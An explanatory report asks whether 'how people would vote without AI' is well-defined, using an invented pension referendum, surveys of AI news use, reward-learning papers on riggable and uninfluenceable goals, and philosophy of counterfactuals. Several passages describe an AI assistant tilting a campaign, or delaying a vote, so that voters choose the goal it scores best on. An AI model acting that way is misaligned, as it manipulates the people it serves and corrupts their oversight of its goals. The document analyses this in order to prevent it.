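# Whether there is a fact about how people would vote without AI when AI supplies most of their information

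## The question and the situation it describes

An electorate's AI-free vote is the decision its members would have made if an AI system had not influenced them. The idea arises in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because an AI that can carry out a public decision may also be able to shape it. The AI-free vote looks like any other historical "what if" when the AI is one source among many, but when most of what voters know about an issue reached them through the AI, it is no longer obvious that there is a fact about how they would have voted without it.

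This report uses one invented example throughout. A country holds a referendum on a pension reform that would raise the retirement age by two years, and 54% vote yes. For some years before the vote, one AI assistant had supplied most voters with their news, analysis and answers to their questions. It summarised the day's events, worked out what the reform would cost someone of a given age and income, and set out the arguments of both campaigns. There was no ballot stuffing, and nobody has caught the assistant in a falsehood. The question is whether the country would have voted yes without the assistant.

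Yes won by eight points. With the same turnout, the reform would have failed if slightly more than four voters in every hundred had moved from yes to no. An assistant that most voters consulted could have caused a shift of that size without much overt persuasion. The order in which it listed the arguments might have been enough, or a tendency to compare pensions with wages instead of prices. The official count is also compatible with the assistant having had no net effect or having reduced the yes vote.

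### Why anyone asks

The losing side in such a referendum has an obvious reason to ask how people would have voted without AI. In alignment, the question matters because it bears on what the AI should do next.

Suppose the government also gives the assistant the job of carrying out whatever the voters decide about pensions. Although this instruction sounds safely democratic, it can give the AI a reason to tilt the campaign, even if the AI has no view about pensions. Suppose a reformed pension scheme is easy to run well and the old one is hard to keep solvent. An AI scored on how well it carries out the voters' choice will then score higher if they choose the reform, and the voters get their information about the reform from that same AI.

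*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes the general form of this problem. An agent learns its reward function (the rule that scores its behaviour) while also trying to maximise its score. If it learns from a human's feedback, it can manipulate the human to change what it learns and so raise its score. The paper is about machine learning, not referendums, but voters who instruct an AI are in the same position as that human.

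A natural fix is to instruct the AI to serve the decision voters would have made without its influence, rather than the one they actually make. If that decision is a settled fact, the AI can't change it during the campaign, so it gains nothing by persuading anyone. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "uninfluenceable" when its result depends only on facts about the environment and never on the learner's actions, and they offer a "counterfactual" method for making any learning process uninfluenceable.

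The repair depends on there being a decision that people would make without the AI's influence. If there is no such decision, the instruction is incomplete, and someone has to decide what "uninfluenced" means. If the AI decides, it regains much of the influence that the new instruction was supposed to take away.

### Three ways the question can fail

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If the AI had not influenced the voters, they would have rejected the reform." The "if" part is called the antecedent. A baseline is a fully described scenario that somebody takes to stand for "without the AI". It specifies who, if anyone, informed the voters in the AI's place, from what date, and what else was different as a result. It must leave out how people voted, because including that would assume the answer.

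These terms let us distinguish three complaints that people easily confuse, because each ends with the claim that nobody can tell how the country would have voted.

One complaint is that "without the AI" does not pick out a single scenario. Suppose a woman drives to work and arrives on time. Without her car, she would still have been on time if she had taken the train, but not if she had walked. Similarly, without the AI, voters might get their information from newspapers and broadcasters, use a rival company's assistant, or have one less source and no replacement. If the reform passes in some of these scenarios and fails in others, the question has no answer until someone specifies which scenario is meant. The ambiguity is harmless if the reform passes in every scenario the question could reasonably refer to. The question is only which side would have won, so the scenarios can differ a fair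 amount in vote share without changing the answer.

Even if everyone agrees that the public broadcaster would have informed voters, and lists every programme it would have shown, there may still be no fact about how the vote would have gone. Suppose a coin stayed in somebody's pocket all day. Some philosophers hold that there is a fact, though a hidden one, about whether it would have landed heads if she had tossed it at noon. Others hold that it might have landed heads and might have landed tails, and that there is nothing further to find out. The example shows that a complete description of the starting point may not be enough to settle what would have happened. It does not show that there is no fact about the pension vote, because a referendum is not a coin toss.

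The remaining complaint is that the fact exists but nobody can discover it. Suppose a woman voted in a secret ballot in 1931 and died without telling anyone how, and officials burned the ballot papers. She voted either yes or no, but no method can now recover which. The AI-free vote on pensions could likewise have a definite result while the evidence for it is unavailable, not least because the country has so few people whom the assistant never reached to compare with the rest.

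The question of how people would vote without AI is well-defined only if it specifies a scenario and there is a fact about how people would vote in it. If the scenario or the fact is missing, the question is indeterminate, which means that no fact makes either answer correct. This is different from not knowing the answer, because a question can be well-defined and still never be answered, as with the question about the 1931 ballot.

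The distinction matters because the complaints call for different responses. If the result is a hidden fact, an AI can estimate it. The AI might put the probability of a yes at 70%, revise that figure in light of better evidence, and still turn out to have favored the wrong answer. If the question is indeterminate, there is no result to estimate, though the 70% could still describe something else, such as the chance of a yes under one particular baseline. More data will not settle the question. Somebody has to make it more precise or replace it, and then it matters a good deal who does so and whether the AI was involved.

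The distinction also rules out two bad inferences. There may be a fact about how the country would have voted without AI even if no study could establish it. And a model's confident prediction of that vote does not show that such a fact exists, because a model can produce a number even when the question is ill-formed.

### How much voters rely on AI now

No survey from 2025 or 2026 describes a country like the invented one. The closest evidence on elections comes from the United States. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,273 US adults between 12 and 18 October 2026, before the midterm elections. Only 8% said they were using AI chatbots for information about the elections, including 11% of those under 50 and 4% of those 50 and older. Of these users, 76% had looked for candidates' positions, 71% had checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, had asked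 for suggestions on how to vote.

Figures for news in general are similar. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), an international survey by a journalism research centre at Oxford, 10% of respondents used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% named AI as their main source of news. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% used chatbots for news, compared with 7% of those who get news once a day. Most users have many other sources of news, unlike the pension voters. Use has not grown everywhere. Press Gazette (2026) reported from the institute's data that use for news reached 14% in South Korea and 12% in Greece but stayed at 6% in the United States and 4% in the United Kingdom.

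Other surveys have produced higher figures, mostly because their questions were broader. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asked 5,397 UK adults whether they had used AI to get news in the past month, and 21% said yes, according to Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026). Asking about the past month rather than the past week adds many occasional users. In separate research on the May 2026 elections in England, Scotland and Wales, Ofcom found that party communications and broadcast news were the dominant sources of election information.

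Chatbots are probably the smaller part of the exposure. Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results, so people see them without choosing to consult an AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults carried out in February, found that 60% said they read such summaries, 30% said they did not and 10% were unsure. In the six countries covered by the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 54% of respondents had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, and 28% of those who had seen one rarely or never clicked through to a source.

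The 60% figure covers AI summaries on any subject, including recipes and train times, so it doesn't measure how many Americans get their political information from AI. The Reuters Institute notes that Google also switches off its AI summaries for some news queries, particularly on breaking stories, though they do appear for more contextual searches about the news. And many respondents to the 2025 survey said they check AI's answers on health or politics against other sources. The figure does show that AI text reaches far more people than the chatbot numbers suggest.

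Some AI-supplied information reaches people through news outlets. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that an average of 20% of respondents across nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news. Someone who reads one on a newspaper's website may never have opened a chatbot. Surveys can only count the AI that people notice and remember, so they may well understate this indirect exposure.

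Today's closest equivalent to the pension voters is probably found in small local races. *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, from the US public radio network NPR, describes a West Virginian graphic designer who spent hours going through the races on his ballot with ChatGPT. A Nashville voter used chatbots to learn about local candidates but not for the House or Senate races. Some of the people NPR interviewed said that the decline of local media had left them with few other sources of information. An AI may therefore already supply most of what a particular voter knows about a county commission race, but there is no sign that it does so for most voters in the county.

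Chatbots also suggest candidates. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test in which its reporters posed as voters with stated preferences in New York races. Four of the five chatbots they tested listed candidates to consider after two or three prompts. Campaigns have also begun writing material so that chatbots will repeat it. This already makes the condition "without AI" harder to define, because when a chatbot passes on a campaign's wording, it is unclear how much of the resulting influence belongs to the AI and how much to the campaign.

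Use is rising. In one of the steeper increases, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 38% of respondents across nine countries had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. The 2025 survey covered only six countries, so the change of sample may explain some of the difference. Figures like these are a poor basis for dating the invented referendum. If weekly chatbot use for news kept growing by three points a year, it would pass half of respondents around 2040. If it doubled every year, as it did from 3% to 6% in six countries between 2024 and 2025, it would pass half by 2029. Even then, using a chatbot weekly would be far from relying on one assistant for most of one's information.

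The strong form of the question, in which an AI supplies most of what most voters know, is about a possible future. The weak form already applies, and it is much easier to make sense of. A typical American voter of October 2026 would still have nearly everything else she reads and watches if she had no chatbot, so imagining her without one changes little about her world. But the pension voters would lose most of what they know about pensions without the assistant, so we have to specify what they would have known before we can say how they would have voted.

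## How the AI-free vote is defined in the theory of reward learning

The theory of reward learning is about agents that must find out what goal to pursue. It defines "without the assistant" exactly, by giving a rule for how the assistant would have behaved instead of treating it as absent. Armstrong and colleagues show that such a rule prevents the agent from controlling what its goal is. They do not show that any one rule is right, and the choice of rule can decide who wins the pension vote.

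### Learning a goal while pursuing it

The agent in their model alternates between taking an action and receiving an observation for a fixed number of turns, n. A history is the record of these actions and observations up to some point. A complete history, written h_n, covers all n turns.

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each possible next action, given the history so far. An environment, written μ, gives the probability of each possible next observation, given the history so far and the agent's latest action. Together they determine the probability of every complete history, which is the product of the probabilities of all its actions under the policy and all its observations in the environment. The agent may not know which environment it is in. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment on some list, and updates these probabilities after each observation.

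The agent's goal is a reward function, R, which gives every complete history a score. Nobody tells the agent which reward function is correct, but it has a learning process, ρ, which specifies the probability P(R | h_n, ρ) that R is correct given the complete history h_n. This definition is broad enough to include an agent that writes a goal on a piece of paper, reads it back and adopts it.

In the paper's running example, a child asks a parent for career advice. The child has one turn, in which it can ask either the mother or the father. The parent answers "banker" or "doctor", and the answer determines the child's goal. There are four possible environments, one for each combination of answers the two parents might give. Bankers get reward more easily, so the banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1.

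The referendum can be described in the same terms. The actions are everything the assistant tells voters, and the observations are the voters' questions and, at the end, their votes. The learning process is the rule that the goal is to run the reformed scheme if a majority votes yes and the old scheme if a majority votes no. The environment is the country, including how its voters would react to anything the assistant might tell them.

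### Riggable and uninfluenceable

Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. The child can then pick a career by choosing which parent to ask, and will ask the mother because banking pays better. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A process is riggable if two policies, starting from the same point in the history, lead to different expected reward functions. The expected reward function under a policy is the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by how probable each is to turn out correct. The two policies differ here because asking the mother gives the banker's reward function for certain, while asking the father gives the doctor's.

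An agent with a riggable learning process will sometimes give up reward to get the goal it prefers. If asking the mother loses the child one point under either goal, then asking her is the worse choice for both a future banker and a future doctor. The child still asks her, because the banker's 10 points minus 1 is more than the doctor's 1.

An uninfluenceable process, by contrast, must have a rule η that gives probabilities P(R | η, μ) for each environment μ. The agent's beliefs about its goal must always follow from this rule and its beliefs about which environment it is in. For example, suppose the parents are certain to agree, but the child doesn't know what they agree on. Asking either parent reveals which world the child lives in, and the child can't change that world by choosing whom to ask.

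Some processes are unriggable but still influenceable. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each parent has a 50% chance of saying banker, so the child cannot change the odds by choosing which parent to ask. But if the parents disagree, that choice still decides the career. A political equivalent would be an assistant that tosses a coin and then campaigns successfully for the side it lands on. If both sides were equally likely to win beforehand, the assistant has not changed the expected result, but the coin toss has decided the vote in place of the voters. *Uninfluenceable agents*, an earlier forum post that defined uninfluenceability, discusses agents of this kind, which randomise their own preferences when the real learning process is slow.

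By these definitions, the instruction to carry out whatever the voters decide is riggable if the assistant can predict that they would vote yes when informed one way and no when informed another.

### The envelope and the formula

To show how to repair a riggable process, Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about an envelope. If the designers tell a new agent to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the learning process is uninfluenceable, because the message already exists. If they tell it to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the message itself. The third instruction is to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope an hour from now "if we had not turned you on". This makes the process uninfluenceable again, because although the agent can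 still put its own message in the envelope, that message is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

The general version works for any learning process ρ and any policy π:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(h_n | π, μ) P(R | h_n, ρ)

On the right, π is the default policy, the behaviour we imagine in place of whatever the agent actually does. P(h_n | π, μ) is the probability that the complete history h_n would occur if an agent followed π in the environment μ. P(R | h_n, ρ) is the probability that the original learning process would assign to R after that history. We multiply these two probabilities for every possible complete history, and Σ means that we add up the results. On the left, η_π is the new rule for getting from environments to reward functions, and its subscript shows which default policy it uses. So P(R | η_π, μ) is the probability that R would have been learned as the goal in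 the environment μ if the agent had followed the default policy.

The new process is uninfluenceable because the formula does not include the agent's actual policy. The agent doesn't know which environment μ is the real one, so at any moment its estimate of the goal is the average of P(R | η_π, μ) over the environments it still considers possible. It can improve this estimate by gathering evidence, but it cannot change the goal it is estimating.

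This removes only one motive for persuasion. The reformed scheme may run better when people like it, and an assistant whose goal is to run it well would then have a reason to make them like it, even though their opinions no longer affect the goal.

The envelope instruction also differs slightly from the formula. The instruction describes a case where nobody turned the agent on. The formula requires a policy for the agent to follow, so the closest it can get to absence is an agent that takes a "do nothing" action at every turn. This makes no difference for an envelope in an empty room, but it might make a large one for an assistant that most of a country consults daily. A voter who has trusted the assistant for years and now gets no reply may well conclude that something is wrong with the reform, while a voter who never had the assistant would have no silence to interpret.

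### Ask the mother or ask the father

If the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the default policy determines which career the child should pursue. If the default is to ask the mother, there is only one possible complete history, in which the child asks her and she says banker. The sum then has only one nonzero term, and the banker's reward function gets probability 1. If the default is to ask the father, the same calculation gives the doctor's reward function probability 1. Both processes are uninfluenceable, so under either one the child can't change its goal by questioning its parents.

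Armstrong and colleagues tested the mother default on a simulated four-by-three board. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east, with money just to the north and a stethoscope just to the south. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The "standard" agent takes its goal from the first parent it visits. The "counterfactual" agent takes its goal from the formula, with a default policy of walking straight to the mother. Both used Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method, to learn their behaviour.

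When the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the counterfactual agent goes directly to the money and scores 9.9. The standard agent also ends up at the money, but scores 9.5 because it makes four extra moves walking to the mother and back. It can already predict her answer, but its goal becomes "banker" only if it actually hears her say so.

The result shows that the repaired process removes a pointless detour. It is not evidence that the mother was the right parent to ask, because the experiment scores both agents by the reward function that the mother default selects. Armstrong and colleagues did not run the father default, but the outcome follows from their scoring rules. With that default, the correct goal would be "doctor". A counterfactual agent would go straight to the stethoscope and score 0.9, while the standard agent would still go to the mother and then the money, and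 score −0.5.

The run in which both parents would say doctor makes a better case for the method, since the goal is then the same whichever parent the default consults. The counterfactual agent collects the stethoscope and scores 0.9. The standard agent avoids both parents. As long as it asks neither, its goal still gives half weight to banking, so it takes the money and credits itself with 4.9, although its score on the correct reward function is −0.1. An assistant in charge of pensions might similarly have reason to put off a referendum that it expected to go the wrong way.

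### Two defaults for the pension vote

The formula gives different goals for the referendum under two invented default policies. Under the first, the assistant declines every question about the reform, and 47% of voters vote yes, so the goal is to keep the old scheme. Under the second, the assistant answers every such question by repeating the government's official leaflet, and 53% vote yes, so the goal is to run the reformed scheme.

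Neither version gives the assistant a reason to campaign in order to change its goal, so both fully meet the formal requirement. The no side could base its case on the declining policy and the yes side on the leaflet policy, and both could cite the same mathematics. A compromise is possible but doesn't help much. A policy may involve chance, so the default could be to toss a coin at the start of the campaign and then either decline or repeat the leaflet throughout. The formula would then give each scheme a probability of one half.

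The freedom to use any default policy suits the paper's aim of showing that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable, because it helps make the construction general. But a person who asks how the country would have voted without the assistant wants one result, and the formula can give different results for different default policies. To get a single answer, someone has to argue for one default on grounds outside the formula.

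Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running, so designers of an uninfluenceable process have to work out a great deal in advance, including what its terms mean. If the process is "asking a parent", somebody has to define "asking" and "parent", a task they put far beyond the scope of their paper. In the pension case, "declines every question about the reform" is similarly ambiguous. A voter of 58 might ask how much she should be saving, and the answer depends on when she can retire. If the assistant assumes the present retirement age, it may make the reform look like a loss, and if it refuses to answer, it withholds ordinary financial advice from millions of people. Different readings of "about the reform" give different default policies, which could produce different winners in a close vote.

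### Could the default be the policy with the least influence?

One reply is that some defaults are better than others because they interfere less. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) build this idea into a method very close to the one above. Their agent pursues the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed policy, π^safe, which they intend to have minimal influence on how the user's feedback shapes the reward function. They suggest that the resulting reward function may be a good indication of what a user wants when no one has manipulated them.

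They draw the method as a diagram with two copies of most variables, one for what actually happens and one for what would have happened under π^safe. The agent's score comes from applying the hypothetical reward function to the actual state of the world. For pensions, that means judging how well the actual scheme runs by the standard the hypothetical vote would have set. *Comparing reward learning reward tampering formalisms*, a forum post on the two frameworks, shows how to translate one into the other. The main difference is that Everitt and colleagues divide observations into states, which earn reward, and data, which carry information about the correct reward function. In the referendum, the votes are data and the pension scheme's finances are part of the state.

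"Minimal influence" does rule out some policies, such as one in which the assistant writes attack advertisements. But influence is the difference between what happens and what would have happened otherwise, so measuring it requires a baseline. The yes vote is six points higher under the leaflet policy than under the declining policy, and either policy can count as the one that influences the vote, depending on which we take as the baseline. When voters depend on the assistant for most of what they know, declining to answer is not neutral, so we can't identify the least influential policy without first choosing a baseline.

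An earlier version of the paper, in which Everitt and colleagues call the method counterfactual reward modelling, gives an example in which the designers must judge whom the agent should learn from. An agent on a small board has to learn whether to collect rocks or diamonds, and both an expert and a fool are willing to instruct it. The safe policy keeps to the left half of the board, where the agent can meet only the expert, so the hypothetical feedback comes from the expert alone. This works because the designers knew who the expert was and where to find her. In a referendum, people disagree about who the experts are and where to find them, and anyone who chooses the leaflet as the default has decided that its author is the person voters should have heard from.

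The same version suggests that designers might train the safe policy in a closed simulation up to a reasonable but subhuman level of competence. This is a sensible precaution against a cunning agent, but for the pension vote it would mean asking how people would have voted with a mediocre assistant, whose answers about pensions would also change votes.

Fixing any default also creates a problem, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. The agent may ignore a real correction from its user if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. Suppose the assistant correctly discovers that the government has underestimated the cost of the reform by half. It tells the voters, and they reject the reform. Under the leaflet default, they would never have heard about the error and would have voted yes. An assistant that follows the formula would then start introducing the reform, even though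 better-informed voters had actually rejected it. Defenders of the AI-free vote could answer that the default should let the assistant report true and important discoveries. Perhaps it should, but that requires a further decision about what counts as improper influence, which has to be made before the formula can be used.

### What the list of environments already contains

Even if everyone agrees on the leaflet policy, the formula still needs P(h_n | π, μ), the probability of each complete history in a campaign that never took place. It gets these probabilities from the environment, which by definition fixes the probability of every observation after every possible history and action, including actions the agent never takes. A country therefore counts as an environment only if it has a settled response, or a settled chance of each response, to every campaign the assistant could have run.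 The formalism allows the assistant to be unsure which country it is in, but it cannot represent a country where there is no fact about how people would have responded or about the chances of each response.

A settled response also differs from a settled chance. Suppose the formula gives a yes under the leaflet policy a probability of 0.7. The vote might have been a matter of chance, with yes the likelier winner, or every country on the list might have a definite result under that policy, with the assistant assigning 70% probability to the countries where yes wins. In proving one of their theorems, Armstrong and colleagues show how to replace any prior with one over deterministic environments, in which every response is certain, without changing any prediction about the agent's observations. The assistant therefore couldn't learn from observation which kind of list to start with. The replacement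 still matters to whether the hypothetical vote had a result, because it puts a definite result where there may have been only a chance. Which description is correct depends on what makes counterfactuals true, and the mathematics works equally well with both.

Everitt and colleagues make a similar assumption. They say an agent can estimate the hypothetical reward function if it results from stable causal mechanisms that the agent can learn and that work the same way in the actual and hypothetical worlds. That is a modest assumption about a user who presses a button when a robot fetches the right object, but a substantial one about the psychology and politics of an electorate that has spent years forming its opinions with an AI assistant's help.

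Commenters on *Uninfluenceable agents* disagree about whether a person's values already exist when learning starts. One describes the usual view, that they do and the agent merely has to discover them, and then a more pessimistic view, that people construct their values over time by reflecting, so there is nothing to discover at the start. Another replies that the values are there all along, implicit in the algorithm that the person's brain is running. The post's author draws a distinction between "narrow" and "ambitious" learning that bears directly on the vote. In the author's view, narrow learning, which in the discussion roughly means learning everyday preferences such as wanting to have a nice time now, gives the same result in many counterfactual situations. Ambitious learning, about how things should go in the long run, depends much more on the details of the counterfactual.

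A pension reform involves both sorts of preference. A voter's wish not to be poor at 80 would probably persist under any default policy. But she may form her view on whether two more years of work is a fair exchange for a solvent scheme only during the campaign, from what the assistant tells her. The formalism can allow for this, because it requires only a fact about which view she would have formed from the leaflet, or at least about the chances of her forming each view. Anyone who writes down the list of environments has assumed that there is such a fact.

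## What makes a statement about a hypothetical vote true

The losing side in the pension referendum claims that if the AI had not influenced the voters, the reform would have failed. Philosophers have several accounts of what makes a sentence like this true, and these accounts imply different answers for the pension vote. They also differ in how much someone has to specify before there is an answer. Below, A stands for the antecedent, that the AI did not influence the voters, and C stands for the consequent, that the reform failed.

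### Which facts stay the same

Much of the modern debate goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in 1947 considered a match that nobody had struck. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, but it assumes that the match was dry, the room contained oxygen and there was little wind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains that we can't complete this list by adding every other fact about the actual world, because one of those facts is that the match did not light.

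Goodman suggested keeping only the facts that are "cotenable" with the antecedent, roughly those that would not have been false if the antecedent had been true. Chateaubriand (2011) explains why logical consistency is too weak a test. Suppose that dry, well-made matches always light when scratched. If we hold fixed that this match was dry, it follows that it would have lit if scratched. If we instead hold fixed that it did not light, the same generalisation implies that it would have been damp if scratched. We reject the second conclusion because the match would not have stayed unlit. But that is the counterfactual we were trying to explain, so the definition is circular.

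The same thing can happen with the vote. Suppose reforms like this one always fail when unions campaign against them and voters have no AI assistant. The unions did campaign against this reform, and it passed. If we hold the unions' campaign fixed, the reform would have failed without the assistant. If we instead hold the result fixed, the generalisation implies that without the assistant the unions would not have campaigned against the reform. The second conclusion is absurd, but we can explain why only by assuming that the result would have been different without the assistant, which is what the losing side set out to prove.

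Other background facts are harder to classify. Suppose the country's newspapers no longer employ anyone who understands pensions. They might still employ such reporters without the assistant, depending on why the reporters left. Deciding whether they would means evaluating another counterfactual, which has background facts of its own.

Most theorists now think that context largely determines which facts to hold fixed when judging a statement about a hypothetical case. The standard illustration comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who imagined Julius Caesar in command during the Korean War. It sounds right to say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his brutality, and that he would have used catapults if it is about his choice of weapons. The speakers don't contradict each other, because one keeps Caesar's character but gives him modern weapons,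 while the other keeps his weapons as well.

People can talk past each other about the referendum in the same way. A campaign manager reviewing the last month might say that the reform would have failed without the AI, because she is imagining today's thinly staffed newspapers trying to explain it. A historian of the press might say that it would have passed, because he is imagining the newspapers with the reporters they had before the assistant took their readers. Both could be right, and in conversation they can ask each other what they mean. An instruction to an AI comes without that conversation, so whoever writes one has to include the background facts.

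### The closest world

In 1968 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed an account that has shaped most later work. Stalnaker, in *A Theory of Conditionals*, used the idea of a possible world, a complete way that things could have been. A world differs from a baseline, which leaves out how people voted, because a world includes every vote. On his account, "if A, it would be that C" is true if C is true in the one world that most resembles the actual world among all those where A is true. In symbols:

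A > C is true at w if and only if C is true at f(A, w)

Here w is the world we are in, and f is a "selection function", which picks the world closest to w where A is true. To evaluate the losing side's claim, we consider the closest world where the AI did not influence the voters and ask what the result is there.

The American philosopher David Lewis thought it implausible that there would always be exactly one closest world. His condition compares worlds in pairs, and he writes the counterfactual with a different symbol:

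A □→ C is true at w if and only if some world where A and C are both true is more similar to w than any world where A is true and C is false

So the losing side is right if some AI-free world where the reform fails is closer to ours than every AI-free world where it passes. (Both philosophers count a counterfactual as trivially true if its antecedent is impossible.) The condition is worded this way to allow for cases with no closest world. Lewis's example in *Philosophical Papers Volume II* is "If I were over 7 feet tall". For any world where he is over 7 feet tall, there is another where he is still over 7 feet but closer to his real height. When there are closest A-worlds, Lewis's condition is just that C is true in all of them, however many tie, and this simpler version is enough for the referendum.

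The closest world without the assistant must differ from the actual one in other ways too. As Lewis writes, "Differences never come singly, but in infinite multitudes." If Caesar had not crossed the Rubicon, his ambitions, or the orders in his camp, or at least the sound of splashing oars would also have been different. Similarly, if nobody in a country had asked the assistant about pensions, people would have argued about different things at dinner, and journalists would have thought different things worth explaining.

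Some differences between worlds are unavoidable, and everyday judgements of similarity are a poor guide to which ones matter most. The philosopher Kit Fine showed this in 1975 with the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war." The sentence seems true. But if there never is a nuclear war, a world where Nixon presses the button and a fault stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world in ruins, so the sentence comes out false. Likewise, the reform in the referendum actually passed, so AI-free worlds where it also passes look more like ours than AI-free worlds where it fails. If we judged by everyday similarity, we would nearly always conclude that the reform would have passed anyway, however strongly the assistant had swayed the voters.

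Lewis answered in 1979 by ranking what counts towards similarity between worlds. Avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature matters most, followed by making the region of exact match with actual history as large as possible, and then avoiding even small violations of law. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. This removes the bias towards a yes, because two countries that both adopt a pension reform after different campaigns resemble each other only approximately. But the ranking gives little help in deciding who would have informed the voters. It could leave a tie between a world where the public broadcaster informed them and one where a rival company's assistant did, because both might match our history for equally long and neither need involve a larger violation of law.

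### Bizet and Verdi

Philosophers usually discuss ties with the example of two composers, Georges Bizet, who was French, and Giuseppe Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would they both have been French or both Italian? *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* observes that there seems to be no good reason to think either world is closer to ours than the other.

On Lewis's account, "they would both be French" is false because both are Italian in some of the closest worlds, and "they would both be Italian" is false because both are French in others. "They would either both be French or both be Italian" is true because it holds in every closest world.

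Stalnaker's original account does not allow ties, so one of the two statements has to be true, even though nothing seems to make it so. In 1981 he revised the account using supervaluation, a method the philosopher Bas van Fraassen had developed for other cases where sentences lack a truth value. When several worlds are equally good candidates, we evaluate the sentence once for each admissible choice of world. A sentence is determinately true if it is true on every choice, determinately false if it is false on every choice, and indeterminate otherwise. "They would both be French" and "they would both be Italian" are each true on one choice and false on another, so both are indeterminate.

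For the referendum, the choices are the AI-free worlds that count as equally close. Suppose there are three, with yes votes of 44%, 47% and 49%. "The reform would have failed" is then determinately true, but "47% would have voted yes" is indeterminate. If a fourth world is just as close and 51% vote yes there, the losing side's claim that the reform would have failed is indeterminate too. One admissible exception has this effect however many worlds there are where the reform fails, so the dispute becomes about which choices are admissible.

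Suppose the reform fails in the closest world where the broadcaster informs the voters and passes in the closest one where a rival assistant does, and these two worlds are equally close to the actual one. The losing side then can't truthfully say that the reform would have failed without the AI. Lewis's account and Stalnaker's later account agree on this, and Lewis notes that supervaluation makes a counterfactual true in exactly the cases where his rule for ties does. The two accounts disagree about whether the losing side's claim is false. If a minister says, "It is false that the reform would have failed without the AI," she is right on Lewis's account. On Stalnaker's, both her statement and the one she denies are indeterminate.

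The difference matters in practice because most listeners would take the minister to mean that the reform would have passed anyway. On Lewis's account this does not follow, since "it would have passed" is also false. It does follow given conditional excluded middle, which Stalnaker accepts and Lewis rejects. This principle holds that either C would have been true if A had been, or C would have been false if A had been. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, illustrate it with the claim that an unflipped coin either would have landed heads or would have landed tails. Supervaluation preserves the principle even in a tie, because "Either the reform would have failed or it would have passed" is true on every choice of world, although neither half is.

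Ordinary speech gives each side some support. Todd and colleagues report that the principle has become more popular because "It's not the case that if A, it would be that C" sounds equivalent to "If A, it would not be that C." Most listeners would hear the minister that way. Lewis appeals to how people use "might". People naturally deny that the reform would have failed by saying that it might have passed, which is much weaker than saying that it would have passed. He argues that anyone who accepts Stalnaker's principle needs a different account of "might", and doubts that they can easily find one. *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, a journal article, sides with Lewis and relies on the same distinction between denying a whole counterfactual and denying only its consequent.

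The claim in the pension case seems better described as indeterminate than as false. If it were false, an official asked whether the reform would have failed could answer "no" and mislead nearly everyone without saying anything untrue. If the official answers "indeterminate", people at least learn that the other side hasn't won the argument either. This is a reason to report the result that way, but it isn't evidence about what counterfactuals mean.

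### Chance instead of similarity

The philosopher Alan Hájek thinks that similarity isn't what makes a counterfactual true. In his view, a counterfactual is typically a hypothetical prediction. We go back to a time when things could have gone either way, suppose that they went a certain way, and ask what would have followed. We don't usually think that resemblance to the past is what makes a prediction about next year true.

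Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), gives the example of someone who makes a long journey and arrives a minute early. If we go by similarity, she would still have arrived on time if she had got lost, because getting lost very briefly would have changed the least. But if one turning was easy to miss and missing it meant a long delay, the most likely way of getting lost would have made her late. Likewise, the AI-free world most like ours might be one where a nearly identical assistant took over and most voters read much the same answers. That could have been very unlikely, for instance if regulators were about to ban such assistants.

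His own condition uses conditional chance, the chance of one thing given another:

A □→ C is true if and only if ch_t(C | A) = 1

The expression ch_t(C | A) is the chance, at time t, that C happens given that A does. The time t is a "fork time", shortly but not too shortly before the events in the antecedent, A. Choosing t is a separate problem when the process lasted years. The losing side is right only if the reform was certain, at t, to fail given that the AI did not influence the voters.

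Hájek sums up the reasons for such a strict condition in two slogans. One is "Chance undermines 'would'!" It is wrong to say that an unflipped fair coin would have landed heads, because tails had the same chance. The other is that unspecificity undermines "would". Hájek and nearly everyone he asked think that "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" is false, even if we are much more likely to go to Rome. The antecedent leaves the city open, so the consequent is too specific.

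Chance and unspecificity are both problems for the referendum. Even if the broadcaster would certainly have replaced the assistant, a scandal in the last week could have changed the result. And "the AI had not influenced the voters" doesn't specify who would have influenced them instead. The two problems can also combine. Hájek cites the philosopher Dorothy Edgington's point that even if the laws of physics leave nothing to chance, "you tossed the coin" doesn't describe the toss in enough detail for those laws to determine a result. Similarly, "the AI had not influenced the voters" doesn't describe what each of several million people would have read.

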